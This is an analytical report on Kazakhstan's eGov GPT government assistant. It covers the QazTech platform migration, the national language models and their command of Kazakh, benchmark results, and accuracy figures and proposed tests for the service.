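The assistant also doesn't control the outcome when an official has to decide. Under a plan for social assistance that was due to start in October, a person submits one application, an AI system collects the information and drafts a decision, and the local government body makes the final decision. The Times of Central Asia distinguishes an error in that system from a chatbot's suggestion of the wrong service. A wrong suggestion usually wastes time, but a family can lose its income if the official simply approves a faulty draft.

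A good application does not speed up the decision, either. The utility applications that Madiyev complained about were delayed because the companies had not acted on them.

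## How more services are connected

The assistant can complete a request only if a state system is ready to receive the application, so most of the work of adding a hundred services happens outside the chat. A language model may need little more than a description and some test messages to recognize another service. The body that provides the service has the harder job of reducing the procedure to questions a person can answer in a conversation, connecting the databases that hold the remaining information, and accepting the application without paper.

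About 90 percent of services are already online, but connecting them to the assistant may still take much work, because an electronic form can be a copy of a paper one. If the form asks for a scanned certificate from another office, the assistant has to ask for it too, and the applicant saves very little. According to Tastanova, Madiyev told the government on 11 August that all services need rebuilding and that central government bodies must speed up the work.

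He did not say whether a service has to be rebuilt before eGov GPT can offer it. The ministry could connect the assistant to the old electronic forms first, which would be quicker but would keep every unnecessary question. Bektenov gave the ministry six months from August to modernize the electronic licensing portal, according to the Prime Minister's website. That runs into February 2027, so if rebuilding has to come first, many licenses and permits will probably miss the year-end deadline.

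### QazTech and the moratorium

The ministry wants government bodies to do this rebuilding on the QazTech platform. At a forum in Astana in early October, Konyashkin said the platform combines infrastructure, security, development tools and ready-made components, according to Astana TV's *AI & Digital Bridge 2026* (2026). A body that needs a new service can therefore start with shared servers and existing components, presumably including login and digital signatures, and write only the code specific to its procedure. According to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's website, the platform also has round-the-clock monitoring and security checks throughout development. Programmers also use "vibe-coding", describing what they want and having a language model write the code.

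Officials have given very different figures for how long development takes with QazTech. In April, the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's website said that QazTech had cut it from several years to between 6 and 18 months. By August the official figure was "weeks and months", and Abuova says several weeks. The difference matters because a service started in August would not be ready until February if it took even six months. Development may have become that much faster, but neither claim comes with a list of projects and their dates.

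QazTech already existed in some form, so the official start date of 1 April 2026 probably marks the general switch to the platform. Under performance targets for 2025 and 2026, published in Adilet, the state's database of legal texts, the heads of government bodies must already build on it. To count as a success, a project must also redesign the underlying procedure and use AI to help cut the processing time for requests by 20 percent. The targets apply personally to the heads and their deputies for digital matters, which gives them a reason to cooperate.

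Usmanova (2025), in *Kazakhstan to impose moratorium on new info systems outside QazTech platform*, reports that President Tokayev signed a decree barring government bodies and quasi-public organizations, such as state companies, from creating new systems outside QazTech starting 1 January 2026. If a project cannot run on QazTech, a commission under the president reviews the case, and the presidential administration oversees compliance, according to Fayzulina, in *Toqayev Approved New Digitalization Rules*. The government wanted to stop bodies from duplicating each other's systems and to make the systems work together, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Implementation of the President's Instructions*.

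### How far the migration has come

The moratorium covers only new systems. Existing ones move under a two-year plan, and Madiyev reported its progress in August. The table compares his figures with the whole electronic government, which has more than 355 systems and web resources, according to Silk Way TV's *Kazakhstan to introduce AITU messenger in all government agencies*.

| Systems in August 2026 | Number | Share of 355 |
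|---|---|---|
| Due to move in 2026 | 39 | 11 percent |
| Of these, nearing completion | 36 | 10 percent |
| Moving or in development outside the plan | 25 | 7 percent |
| Fully running on QazTech | 10 | 3 percent |

The shares are rough because some of the 355 are ordinary websites that may never need to move, and some of the 25 may be entirely new. The categories also overlap. Since 36 and 10 add up to seven more than 39, at least seven of the ten running systems must belong to the 36 or to the 25 outside the plan.

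According to the headline of the official account, all state bodies had transferred to QazTech. On the same day, Forbes.kz's *Когда казахстанские госорганы перейдут на единую платформу разработки QazTech* (2026) ("When Kazakhstan's State Bodies Will Move to the Unified QazTech Development Platform") described the transfer as planned. Madiyev said that all government agencies "are already working with QazTech", which could be true of a ministry that has moved only one of its systems.

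On 6 October he said that this year's migration plan was 92 percent complete, according to Astana TV. Since 36 out of 39 is also 92 percent, he may have been repeating the August count, or the 36 systems may have gone from nearly finished to finished since then.

Even a precise count of systems would be a poor measure of how many services are ready for eGov GPT, because one system can support dozens of services and another may be an internal archive that citizens never use. The ministry does not seem to have published a list of the services each system supports.

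### The gateway and eGov 3.0

A rebuilt service still needs data. According to Mun's *Digital Qazaqstan* slides (2026), there are more than 300 state databases, and the state's platform for building AI agents had connected more than 120 of them. It is unclear whether eGov GPT gets its data through that platform. If it does, it can reach fewer than half of the databases, though these may well include the ones people need most often.

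The ministry has launched a new e-government gateway to carry this data, which increased maximum throughput and speed by 2.5 times, according to the Prime Minister's website. More than 19 billion transactions passed through the gateway in the past year, or about 600 a second on average, and the load grows by 25 percent a year. If the old gateway was full, the new one has room for about four years of growth at that rate (1.25⁴ ≈ 2.4).

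The assistant should add little to this load. The gateway handles roughly 65 transactions for each service the state delivers, though many of these are unrelated to a citizen's request. At that rate, the first 150,000 uses of eGov GPT would have produced about 10 million transactions, a tiny fraction of the total. Most people who use the chat would otherwise have applied through the portal or the app, which also draw on state data. More capacity helps during busy periods, but it does not create missing connections. For each new connection, the two bodies must still agree on which data to share, in what format and on what legal basis.

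eGov 3.0, the new version of the portal, went live a few days before the August meeting. Madiyev said that the old one had been working at the limit of its technical capacity. The new version, built on QazTech, removes unnecessary requirements and steps and includes a feedback form. Only some of the most requested services had moved to the new format at launch, as Ak Zhaiyk's *В Казахстане запустили обновлённый портал eGov 3.0* ("Kazakhstan Launches Updated eGov 3.0 Portal") reports. Konyashkin told the October forum that the change goes beyond the portal's design to a complete rebuild of the system, which should let the government introduce new services faster.

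At the same forum, Shyngys Orazalimov, acting head of the state company National Information Technologies, described a move from a catalog that people search themselves to a digital guide that takes them through every stage. He said the state is doing this through eGov GPT in the eGov Mobile app. If the portal, the app and the chat all use the same rebuilt service, the responsible body needs to simplify it only once. Connecting the hundred additional services would then be considerably cheaper than running a hundred separate chat projects, although the first rebuild still has to happen.

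### First-grade enrollment as an example

Madiyev's main example of a rebuilt service was enrollment in first grade. His ministry rebuilt it on QazTech with the Ministry of Education and Kazakhtelecom, the national telecommunications company. By 11 August, the service had processed more than 365,000 applications and was in its second month without a failure.

The official account does not compare the old and new procedures, but the requirements for a rebuild are fairly clear. The education system has to be able to look up the state's existing records on the child. It also needs a current count of free places, which only the schools or local education departments can supply. Finally, schools have to accept the electronic application as sufficient, without asking parents to bring the same papers in person.

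Once this works, eGov GPT only has to collect the parent's answers and pass them to the enrollment service.

The record of no failures is encouraging, since parents tend to apply in waves and a crash would affect many of them at once. But the claim is the ministry's own and covers a short period. A service that failed once a month on average would still have about a 14 percent chance of getting through two months without a failure (e⁻² ≈ 0.14, if failures are independent). "Failure" also seems to mean that the system stopped working, and a system can keep running while giving a child the wrong place in the queue. The 365,000 applications that it "successfully processed" may not all have led to a school place.

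Madiyev also made the broader claim that the ministry had "practically stopped recording failures" in digital services after moving them to QazTech, but the account doesn't give the number of failures before or after the move. He presumably chose enrollment as his example because it had gone well, so it shows what a rebuilt service can achieve but is weaker evidence of how the other systems are doing.

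### When other bodies have to accept the application

Enrollment involved two ministries and one company, but other services depend on many more offices. The Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *AI Increases Objectivity and Speed in Provision of Social Services* describes a social support platform that has operated in all 20 regions since June 2026. Local government bodies use it to provide 13 kinds of support without asking applicants for supporting documents, and the Labor Ministry planned to accept applications through eGov Mobile from September.

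This suggests that services may become available in groups. Once the local bodies work on one platform, the ministry could in principle connect all 13 kinds of support to eGov GPT at about the same time. A few such rebuilds would explain a long period with almost no new services followed by a sudden increase, though there is no sign yet that the ministry has connected these 13.

Utility companies are a harder case. Tastanova reports that, according to Madiyev, their approvals are part of the procedures for allocating land and connecting buildings to networks, where applications systematically miss their deadlines. He named the water company Almaty Su, the power company Pavlodarenergo and the regional branches of the gas company QazaqGaz Aimaq as the worst performers. Only the capital and the Almaty and Zhetisu regions had organized the work properly.

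Rebuilding a service sometimes shows that a step serves no purpose. The government is digitizing its register of state functions and using AI to analyze them, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Digitization of the Register of Government Functions Is Underway in Kazakhstan*. The Ministry of Finance examines what the functions cost, and the Ministry of National Economy decides which ones matter most. If the government abolishes a certificate as a result, people benefit more than they would from an assistant that helps them request it, though eGov GPT gains no new service.

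### The rule on agencies' own assistants

According to Ahn, central government bodies have been ordered to stop building their own AI agents for citizens unless the agents connect to eGov GPT. He mentions this in one sentence of an opinion article and does not say who gave the order or when. The official account of Bektenov's orders on 11 August does not include it. The order is plausible, but its text does not seem to be public, so its exact terms are unknown.

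The reported rule on AI agents would follow an earlier decision about mobile apps. Kazakhstan Today's *Kazakhstan to Merge All Government Mobile Services into eGov and Aitu* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the Digital Headquarters, a body chaired by Bektenov, prohibited government bodies from developing separate apps. They must offer their mobile services through eGov or Aitu, a domestic digital platform. The reported rule on AI agents is milder because agencies may still build their own agents if they connect them.

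"Connect" could mean different things. At a minimum, eGov GPT would give people a link to the tax authority's assistant, where they would have to start again. A stronger connection would pass on the whole request and bring back the result, so people would never need to know which agency they were dealing with. This would help the ministry reach its target, since agencies would do part of the work of adding services. It would also require common rules for passing on a person's identity and answers, which officials do not seem to have published.

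The rule can delay agencies that are ahead of the others. A tax office knows tax procedures better than the ministry does, but it may have to hold back a good assistant until the ministry is ready to connect it. A commission can grant exceptions to the moratorium on information systems, but Ahn mentions no such procedure for AI agents.

### One platform and shared faults

A shared platform is probably safer day to day than hundreds of separate systems. A small agency may not have the staff to watch its servers at night or install security updates quickly, while one central team can do both for everyone. But when the platform breaks, many services can fail at once.

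Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 services run on separate systems, each down 1 percent of the time. All 50 would almost never fail together. If the ministry moved them to one platform that was down only 0.2 percent of the time, each service would have a fifth as much downtime, but for about 17 hours a year people couldn't use any of them. Whether that is better for users also depends on when the outages happen. Seventeen hours spread over many nights would bother few people, while a single outage on the last day to apply for school could affect tens of thousands.

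The danger is not entirely new, since the state's systems already depended on one gateway. QazTech adds a second shared layer, and eGov GPT adds a third for people who apply through the chat. A security flaw in a shared login component could likewise expose every service that uses it, although programmers would need to fix it only once. Careful review of shared components is more important when a language model writes the code, because a faulty component can quickly end up in many services.

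There are also fewer and fewer alternatives. Under the migration plan, the government shuts down outdated systems, so an agency may have no old version to return to. If the assistant fails, people can still go to the Public Service Centers, but the terminals in the converted centers will have lost it too. A failure of QazTech or the gateway could also stop the consultants there from processing applications. The government could reduce this risk by keeping the old system available for some weeks after each move and giving the centers a way to accept urgent applications offline.

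There is little evidence for judging the size of the risk. Madiyev says failures have practically stopped, but he speaks for the ministry that promotes the platform, and the official account cites no independent audit. A public log of how long each outage lasted and how many services it affected would show whether the move to QazTech has made long, widespread failures rarer or only reduced the small ones.

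## The language models and their command of Kazakh

eGov GPT can call on several language models, but the public knows the name of only one, AlemLLM, and knows it second-hand. According to Ahn, Konyashkin called AlemLLM the country's main national model and said that people can also write to the assistant in English, or mix languages as they do in everyday speech. Konyashkin's original statement does not seem to be online, and no official has named the other models. The "GPT" in the assistant's name is no clue, since the abbreviation (generative pre-trained transformer) describes a general type of language model as well as OpenAI's products.

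The "alem.gpt" assistant that Jensen Huang saw in October uses AI models on Alem.Cloud, a supercomputer in Astana, according to GOV.KZ. If eGov GPT uses the same models, it probably doesn't rely on ChatGPT or similar services, which run on their makers' computers. It could still use a foreign open-weight model, one published so that others can run their own copies, though nobody has said that it does. All three of Kazakhstan's national models also seem to have started from foreign ones, so the assistant would depend on foreign work even if it used one of those.

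The other two national models, KazLLM and Sherkala, are the obvious candidates for the unnamed ones. NITEC's *Sovereign computing infrastructure* describes KazLLM as the model for government services and digital platforms, AlemLLM as the one for complex tasks and "intelligent government services", and Sherkala as a light model for fast answers. Before the alem.ai center opened in 2025, Astana Hub reported that developers were using KazLLM to build assistants for eGov. It is not known whether eGov GPT includes any of that work.

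### Three national models

Developers usually give a model's size in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. They measure the training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. More of either usually improves a model, though a small model with good data can outperform a larger one.

| Model | Parameters | Built by | Starting point | Training text |
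|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlemLLM | 247 billion, 22 billion active at a time | Astana Hub, with help from 01.AI | Probably Yi-Lightning | 1.3 trillion tokens, languages not published |
| KazLLM | 70 billion | ISSAI, Nazarbayev University | Llama 3.1 | 148 billion tokens |
| Sherkala | 8 billion | MBZUAI, Inception and Cerebras | Llama 3.1 | 45.3 billion tokens, 19.45 billion of them Kazakh |

The Institute of Smart Systems and Artificial Intelligence (ISSAI) built the first of the models, KazLLM, between April and December 2024 at the government's request. It started from Llama 3.1, an open-weight model by the American company Meta. A telecommunications company lent the institute eight servers for the training, according to ISSAI (2026). The training text came from Kazakh websites, news and online libraries. Nazarbayev University says the team also synthesized and translated material, so part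 of the text is not original Kazakh writing. ISSAI released KazLLM and a smaller version with 8 billion parameters to the public for non-commercial use only, and gave Astana Hub a separate license.

The institute has not worked on KazLLM since that transfer in December 2024, because nobody asked it to. In February 2026 it did not know where the model was being used. It pointed out that new models appear about every six months. If eGov GPT uses KazLLM in its original form, it is using a two-year-old model.

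MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, developed Sherkala with two companies, Inception and Cerebras. They also started from Llama 3.1 and continued its training with equal amounts of Kazakh and English, plus 6.4 billion tokens of Russian and Turkish. According to the developers' report, *Sherkala-Chat* (2025), the English text makes up for the shortage of good Kazakh text because a model can apply some of what it learns in one language to another. They included Russian because people in Kazakhstan use it widely at work and in universities, and Turkish because it is related to Kazakh.

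AlemLLM's origin is less clear, but Astana Hub probably adapted it from a Chinese model. It became public in August 2025, and The Astana Times' *AlemLLM Kazakh Language Model Now Publicly Available* says it runs on the "YuAI Lightning platform". El.kz uses the same name and connects the model with a visit by Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese company 01.AI. That company has a model called Yi-Lightning, so "YuAI" is almost certainly a misspelling. The model card, a description that Astana Hub published with the model, calls AlemLLM "customized" and credits 01.AI with technical support.

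Dmitry Mun, by then head of the company Q.AI, gave the figure of 1.3 trillion tokens, as reported in Kazpravda.kz's *Искусственный интеллект становится частью государственных услуг* (2026) ("Artificial Intelligence Is Becoming Part of Public Services"). He did not say how many of the tokens were Kazakh, but most of them can hardly have been. Sherkala's developers managed to gather 19.45 billion Kazakh tokens, which would be 1.5 percent of the total. The rest must be mainly other languages, machine-translated text or repetition. The figure may also include 01.AI's original training.

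### Fitting AlemLLM into memory

AlemLLM has a mixture-of-experts design, in which many layers contain separate subnetworks, called "experts", and a small router picks a few of them for each token. AlemLLM therefore uses only about 9 percent of its parameters for each token, while an ordinary model uses all of them. The division of work among the experts emerges during training and often has no simple meaning, and the experts do not specialize in subjects such as housing or schools.

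The design saves computation. A model needs roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, so AlemLLM needs about 44 billion operations per token, and KazLLM, which always uses all of its parameters, needs about 140 billion. AlemLLM, the largest national model, should therefore take less than a third of the computation of KazLLM, the second largest.

It does not save memory, because the next token may need different experts and all of them have to be ready. In the standard version each parameter takes up 2 bytes:

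247 billion × 2 bytes = 494 gigabytes.

One NVIDIA H200, the type of chip in Alem.Cloud, has 141 gigabytes of memory. AlemLLM takes up 494 gigabytes, so it needs at least four chips, which leaves about 70 gigabytes for conversations in progress. The setup in the model card uses eight chips, which leaves much more room for long conversations or many users. The card also describes a compressed version with 1 byte per parameter, which would barely fit on two. KazLLM would fill almost all of a single chip, and Sherkala about a ninth of one.

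Alem.Cloud has far more chips than this. It consists of 64 servers made by the American company HPE, and GOV.KZ's *Kazakhstan entered the TOP 100 supercomputers in the world* says that the Emirati company Presight helped to build it. Mun said it has 512 chips, or eight per server, so each server could hold one copy of AlemLLM. eGov GPT was used 150,000 times between April and August, or about once a minute on average, which a single server could probably handle. Computing power is therefore unlikely to limit the assistant soon, even though the cluster also trains models and serves other users.

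The number of chips is not quite certain. *National Supercomputer*, a page by the cluster's operator, NITEC, gives 496, which would be 62 servers. NITEC may have set two servers aside, or the figures may date from different stages of the project.

Sources also disagree about Alem.Cloud's place in the TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers published every June and November. It ranked 86th in November 2025 and 104th in June 2026. Its speed was 20.48 petaflops (about 20 quadrillion operations per second) in both lists, but other computers had overtaken it. Mun still gave the rank as 86th in August 2026, and NITEC shows the old and new ranks on the same web page. The rank has probably changed again in the November 2026 list. The rank is of little use for judging the assistant, because the TOP500 test measures how fast a computer solves a very large system of equations, and a conversation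 about a school place needs only a small part of the cluster.

### Why Kazakh is harder than Russian

Kazakh is the language of more than fourteen million people, about 70 percent of the population, but much less text exists in it than in Russian. This is partly because of how people in Kazakhstan use the two languages. *KazMMLU* (Togmanov, Mukhituly and colleagues, 2025) explains that most schools teach in Kazakh, while Russian still dominates in universities and in fields such as law, medicine and engineering. Kazakh text is therefore especially scarce on the professional subjects that matter for government services.

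The structure of the language makes the shortage worse. Kazakh builds words by adding suffixes one after another. *Мекенжай* means "address", and *мекенжайымыздан* means "from our address", with one suffix for "our" and another for "from". Russian uses three words for this. A Kazakh noun can have dozens of forms, while a Russian noun has at most about twelve. Each Kazakh form therefore appears less often in a given amount of text, and a model has fewer examples of it to learn from.

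A language model's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, keeps common words whole and splits rare ones. If it was trained mainly on English, it will split a long Kazakh word into many short pieces that mean nothing by themselves. The model then has to learn how the pieces fit together, and it needs more steps to read or write the same sentence, which makes it slower. Sherkala's developers added Kazakh words to Llama's tokenizer for this reason.

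Official Kazakh is another difficulty. In February, El.kz wrote that the national models had to handle administrative style, regulatory terms and the specifics of government documents, among other things. The assistant has to match a person's everyday words to the official name of a service and turn official conditions into plain questions. Someone who speaks Kazakh at home may know an official term better in Russian than in Kazakh.

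That is one reason people mix the languages. A person might ask "Прописканы қалай ауыстырамын?" ("How do I change my residence registration?"), where the first word is Russian with a Kazakh ending and the other two are Kazakh. A program that identifies the language of a message and then looks up the words in that language could easily fail on it. A language model trained on both languages has a better chance, because it can process the whole sentence at once. Typing adds to the difficulty, since people with a Russian keyboard often replace the special Kazakh letters and write *калай* for *қалай*. When people speak their requests, the speech recognition program has to handle the switch between languages before the language model receives the text.

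Mixed phrasing is common in conversation but much rarer in books, news and official documents, so even a large collection of good Kazakh text may contain little of it. The messages people send to eGov GPT would be better training material, if the state is allowed to use them. Konyashkin's statement that the platform understands such phrasing is plausible, but he seems to have given no figures.

### Benchmark scores in Kazakh and Russian

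KazMMLU is the largest published test of language models made from Kazakhstan's own exams and textbooks. Togmanov and colleagues collected 10,969 multiple-choice questions in Kazakh and 12,031 in Russian, and had native speakers check them. They tested 26 models and, for the main results, wrote the instructions in English and left the questions in their original language.

GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, answered 75.7 percent of the questions correctly, and DeepSeek V3, an open-weight Chinese model, 75.6 percent. The largest version of Llama 3.1 in the test scored 55.2 percent. The weakest models scored 22 to 24 percent, about what guessing would give. These results date from February 2025 and are weak evidence of how well the models of late 2026 perform.

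The researchers compared the languages using only the school questions, because the university questions exist only in Russian. GPT-4o had the best Kazakh score, 76.9 percent, and DeepSeek V3 had the best Russian score, 81.8 percent. Most models did slightly better in Russian, but the Kazakh and Russian questions are not translations of each other, so some of the difference may be because the Kazakh questions are harder.

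KazMMLU also does not test the Kazakh vocabulary that eGov GPT needs most. Its questions on law and the state are at university level and therefore all in Russian. A model could score well on the whole test even if it could not interpret any Kazakh legal terms.

The small version of KazLLM, the only national model in the test, scored a disappointing 40.1 percent. This was higher than the basic Llama 3.1 of the same size (38.0) but lower than the version Meta trained to follow instructions (41.6). ISSAI reports that its models beat the original Llama models on a combined score. The two results are compatible because the institute used other tests, some adapted to Kazakh from other languages.

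The newest scores for the larger national models come from AlemLLM's 2025 model card. They are averages over six well-known tests of general knowledge, reasoning, school science, arithmetic and reading. The table converts them to percentages and adds the difference between the two languages.

| Model | Kazakh | Russian | English | Russian minus Kazakh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlemLLM | 82.6 | 84.8 | 92.1 | 2.2 |
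| Yi-Lightning | 81.2 | 83.4 | 90.9 | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 79.8 | 84.5 | 90.8 | 4.7 |
| GPT-4o | 77.6 | 80.8 | 86.2 | 3.2 |
| KazLLM, 70 billion | 76.6 | 74.8 | 85.5 | −1.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 63.9 | 75.2 | 84.1 | 11.3 |
| QwQ, 32 billion | 62.8 | 84.0 | 91.4 | 21.2 |

Training on Kazakh can greatly improve a model's command of the language. KazLLM scored almost 13 points more than Llama in Kazakh and about the same in Russian. AlemLLM scored only 1.4 points more than Yi-Lightning in Kazakh, the same gain as in Russian and barely more than in English. If Astana Hub did start from Yi-Lightning, that model was already good at Kazakh, and the customization did not improve Kazakh in particular, at least not in ways these tests can detect.

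An official told El.kz in 2025 that AlemLLM exceeded ChatGPT and Gemini in Kazakh. AlemLLM's model card shows it ahead of GPT-4o on average across six tests, but behind on the one that asks for the most sensible continuation of a text. The card does not include Gemini. Astana Hub ran the comparison itself, and OpenAI and Google have released newer models since.

For eGov GPT, the last column may matter more than the first. If the differences carried over to government services, a Kazakh speaker would be only slightly worse off than a Russian speaker with AlemLLM, but much worse off with some other models. QwQ's weak Kazakh could not be predicted from its excellent Russian. The assistant can use several models, so the ministry would have to check each of them in both languages. Sending simple requests to a smaller model could save computation and money without lowering quality in Russian,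 but make the assistant noticeably worse in Kazakh.

Scores for the models of 2026 are hard to find, but new tests exist. *ChatGPT's Kazakh Language Push Shows Why AI Must Go Beyond English* (Omirgazy, 2026) describes a set of tests that the association Qazaq Tili developed with OpenAI. The set was written in Kazakh from the start and covers grammar, natural speech, proverbs, translation, safety and other subjects. A separate test has 500 questions on history, traditions and culture. The article gives no scores, and the tests don't seem to cover government procedures or mixed speech.

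The same project has collected 14 billion tokens of Kazakh text, some of it on law, to improve ChatGPT. Foreign models may therefore soon handle Kazakh better than the national ones, if they don't already. eGov GPT could benefit only if it were able to use the foreign models, or if Qazaq Tili also shared the collection with the developers of AlemLLM.

### Training on government texts

The research closest to eGov GPT's task is *Instruction Tuning on Public Government and Cultural Data for Low-Resource Language* by Laiyk, Orel and colleagues (2025). They wanted to teach models about Kazakhstan's institutions and culture, because models asked how to get a passport tend to describe the procedure in a better-documented country.

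Researchers collected 1,376 short texts from the government portal gov.kz and 4,400 on Kazakh culture. They used GPT-4o to turn these into 10,600 pairs of questions and answers in Kazakh, 6,200 of them about government. Twelve native speakers checked and corrected every pair, and the researchers used the pairs to train versions of three open-weight models, Qwen, Gemma and Falcon. All three improved at multiple-choice questions and at writing answers.

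GPT-4o's Kazakh was usually factually correct but often badly written. Before correction, only 19 percent of the government pairs were free of errors, compared with 28 percent of the cultural ones. The most common faults were in structure (34 percent) and grammar (29 percent), followed by word choice (18 percent). GPT-4o was still the best of the four models the researchers had considered for the job, and in an earlier sample two native speakers had given it 4.4 out of 5 for factual correctness.

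In one published example, GPT-4o generated a question about which document is necessary if a child is born abroad and one parent is a foreigner, but left out that the question was about the child's passport. The answer, a notarized consent from the foreign parent, is correct for a passport but may be wrong for other purposes. A chat assistant that dropped the same detail could lead a family to get a notarized consent they don't need.

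The study does not show that the ministry should train its models in this way. The government texts come to only about 250,000 characters, much less than a full description of 1,300 services would need. When a procedure changes, as several do on 5 December, a model trained on the old rules keeps giving the old answer until it is retrained. It is usually safer to have the software look up the current official text and give it to the model with the person's question. ISSAI recommends this kind of lookup as a general safeguard against errors. Training could then concentrate on the language, including everyday names for services and mixed phrasing.

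Lookup doesn't prevent bad grammar, though. For the most important messages, such as the summary before confirmation, native speakers could write a fixed text for each service in Kazakh and Russian, with gaps for names, addresses and dates. That would be 300 texts for 150 services, a small job compared with rebuilding the services.

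## Tests of the assistant and of similar ones abroad

There seems to be no published test of eGov GPT. Benchmarks such as KazMMLU test language models by themselves, without the forms and state databases an assistant also needs. The closest substitute is a set of accuracy figures for eGov AI, the earlier assistant, which answered questions but did not prepare applications. Officials showed these figures in the National AI Platform slides at an International Telecommunication Union (ITU) webinar in December 2025.

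The ministry has probably tested eGov GPT without publishing the results. The same slides list stress tests and checks of quality and bias among the requirements of Kazakhstan's law on AI, and it would be strange to launch such a system without testing it.

### The accuracy of eGov AI

| Test of eGov AI | Accuracy | Number of questions | Graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 48.2 percent | Not stated | Not stated |
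| Second round | 71.7 percent | Not stated | Not stated |
| Third round | 75.3 percent | Not stated | Not stated |
| Manual test, general version | 86 percent | Not stated | Staff of "NAO" |
| Manual test, Kazakh version | 84 percent | 2,475 | Staff of "NAO" |

The share of wrong answers fell from 51.8 percent in the first round to 24.7 percent in the third. All but 3.6 points of that drop came in the second round. It is unclear whether the developers used the same questions each time. If they did, they may have fixed the specific answers that had failed, and the assistant would then have improved less on new questions.

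The slides list the 86 percent separately from the three earlier rounds, as the result of manual testing, so the earlier scores may come from a program or from users' ratings. Ratings are plausible because the slides give a tax assistant's accuracy, 60 percent, next to a count of 1,196 user reviews. The ministry had also sent notifications to more than 700,000 people as part of further trials of eGov AI. Users may give a correct answer a bad rating if it tells them that they do not qualify for a benefit, so some of the rise from 75 to 86 percent could come from a switch from user ratings to staff testing.

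"NAO" is a Russian abbreviation for a non-commercial joint-stock company. Here it probably means the state corporation that runs the Public Service Centers, which appears elsewhere in the slides as "NAO GK". Its staff know the procedures well and should be good at spotting a wrong document or deadline. They are less able to judge whether an answer is clear to a first-time applicant, because they can fill in what it leaves out. If they also wrote the questions, they may have used official terms where most people would write *прописка*.

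### How precise the 84 percent is

With 2,475 questions, chance alone has little effect on the result. The usual margin of error for a percentage, at 95 percent confidence, is

1.96 × √(0.84 × 0.16 ÷ 2,475) ≈ 0.014,

or about 1.4 points either way. If the questions were a random sample of what Kazakh speakers ask, the true accuracy would probably be between 82.6 and 85.4 percent. Nearly 400 of the answers were wrong.

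The real uncertainty is larger, because the formula treats every question as independent. Testers usually write several questions about each service, and if the assistant has the wrong rule for a service, it will get most of them wrong. If the test covered 50 services with about 50 questions each, and results within a service were weakly correlated (0.1), the margin would be √(1 + 49 × 0.1) ≈ 2.4 times as wide, or about 3.5 points.

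The average is also a poor guide to performance on any one service. With 50 questions on address registration, the margin of error for that service would be about 10 points. An assistant could score 84 percent overall and still fail half the time on a service that thousands of people need. A table of results by service would show this, but the slides contain only the average.

The two manual tests cannot show whether eGov AI was worse in Kazakh. Ahn points out that the slides do not give the language of the general version's test. Even if it was Russian, a two-point difference is too small to interpret. If that test also used 2,475 questions, the margin on the difference would be about 2.0 points, so chance could just barely explain the gap. With 500 questions, the margin would be 3.4 points, and the results would be compatible with no gap or with one of more than five points.

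### From correct answers to completed requests

Even a precise accuracy figure for eGov AI would not give the share of requests that eGov GPT completes. The new assistant has more to do, and an error at any step can spoil the result. Suppose it must choose the right service, fill in the application correctly and submit it to the right office. If each step succeeds 95 percent of the time and failures are independent, it completes

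0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.857,

or about 86 percent of requests. To complete 95 percent, it would need a success rate of about 98.3 percent at each step.

Independence is a fairly pessimistic assumption because failures may concentrate in the same difficult requests, such as long spoken messages in two languages. If the same 5 percent of requests failed at every step, 95 percent would still succeed, but if the steps failed on entirely different requests, 85 percent would. The completion rate in this example is therefore between 85 and 95 percent, and only a test that follows requests from start to finish can measure it.

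Choosing one of 50 services is probably easier than answering any question about more than a thousand, and the models have presumably improved since 2025, so eGov GPT probably chooses the right service more often than eGov AI answered correctly in Kazakh. If it only matched eGov AI's score, and the other two steps each succeeded 95 percent of the time, it would complete about 76 percent of requests. People can also correct the assistant before they confirm an application. If they caught half of the errors at each step, the 86 percent in the first example would rise to about 93 percent (0.975³ ≈ 0.927).

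### Ahn's proposed test

Ahn proposes a test that would directly measure whether requests are completed. For each service eGov GPT handles, native speakers would write the same realistic scenarios in Kazakh and in Russian. Several testers would then put each scenario to the assistant, both typed and spoken, using dedicated accounts in eGov Mobile and at terminals in several of the new offices. Requests that mix the two languages would form a separate group. The testers would check the answers against the official procedures and follow each request to its outcome, and the results would be public.

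Using the same scenarios in both languages is the best feature of the design, because it largely avoids the problem with KazMMLU, whose Kazakh and Russian questions differ, and makes the comparison more precise. For example, if the assistant succeeded 90 percent of the time in Russian and 85 percent in Kazakh, the margin of error on the difference would be about 4.1 points with two unrelated sets of 500 scenarios. With 500 matched scenarios, it could be about 2.9 points, if 8 percent of them succeeded only in Russian and 3 percent only in Kazakh. A four-point gap would then be detectable, but not with unrelated sets.

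Several testers are useful because a language model can give different answers to the same message, and voices and accents vary. But three people testing one scenario provide less information than three scenarios, so if money is short, it would be better to write more scenarios than to hire more testers.

Such a test would take a modest amount of work. Ten scenarios for each of 50 services, phrased in Kazakh, Russian and a mix of the two, and both typed and spoken, would make 3,000 requests. If three testers tried each request, there would be 9,000 attempts. At ten minutes each, they would take 1,500 hours, or about two weeks for twenty people. Writing the scenarios and checking the outcomes would take additional time.

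Following a request to its outcome is harder, because a successful test changes the state's records. For example, a tester who registers a new address changes their official place of residence. The dedicated accounts would need to belong to fictional people in the state's systems, or the ministry would have to reverse each change. For benefits and permits, the test could end when the responsible body accepts the application as complete, since the decision does not depend on the assistant.

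Ahn wants missed referrals to consultants recorded. Testers should also count unnecessary referrals, because an assistant could avoid submitting any wrong applications by sending everyone to a consultant. It would also make sense to include requests for services that eGov GPT does not offer, to see whether it declines them.

### Why exports come into it

Ahn proposes the test now because Kazakhstan already gives parts of its electronic government to other countries. Since December 2023 it has signed agreements to transfer eGov modules to Tajikistan, Sierra Leone and Togo. The modules include Smart Bridge, which helps information systems exchange data, and Smart Data Ukimet, which analyzes government data. Grants from KazAID, Kazakhstan's development agency, cover the transfers, so the recipients do not pay Kazakhstan for the modules. In September 2026 the ITU added specifications based on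 Smart Data Ukimet to its global repository of building blocks for digital government.

eGov GPT could be next, Ahn argues. He cites Sangbu Kim, a vice president of the World Bank, who told The Astana Times in June that the country had a good chance of exporting digital services and AI. A government considering the assistant would want to know how well it works in the languages people actually use. There is no sign yet, however, that Kazakhstan has offered eGov GPT to anyone.

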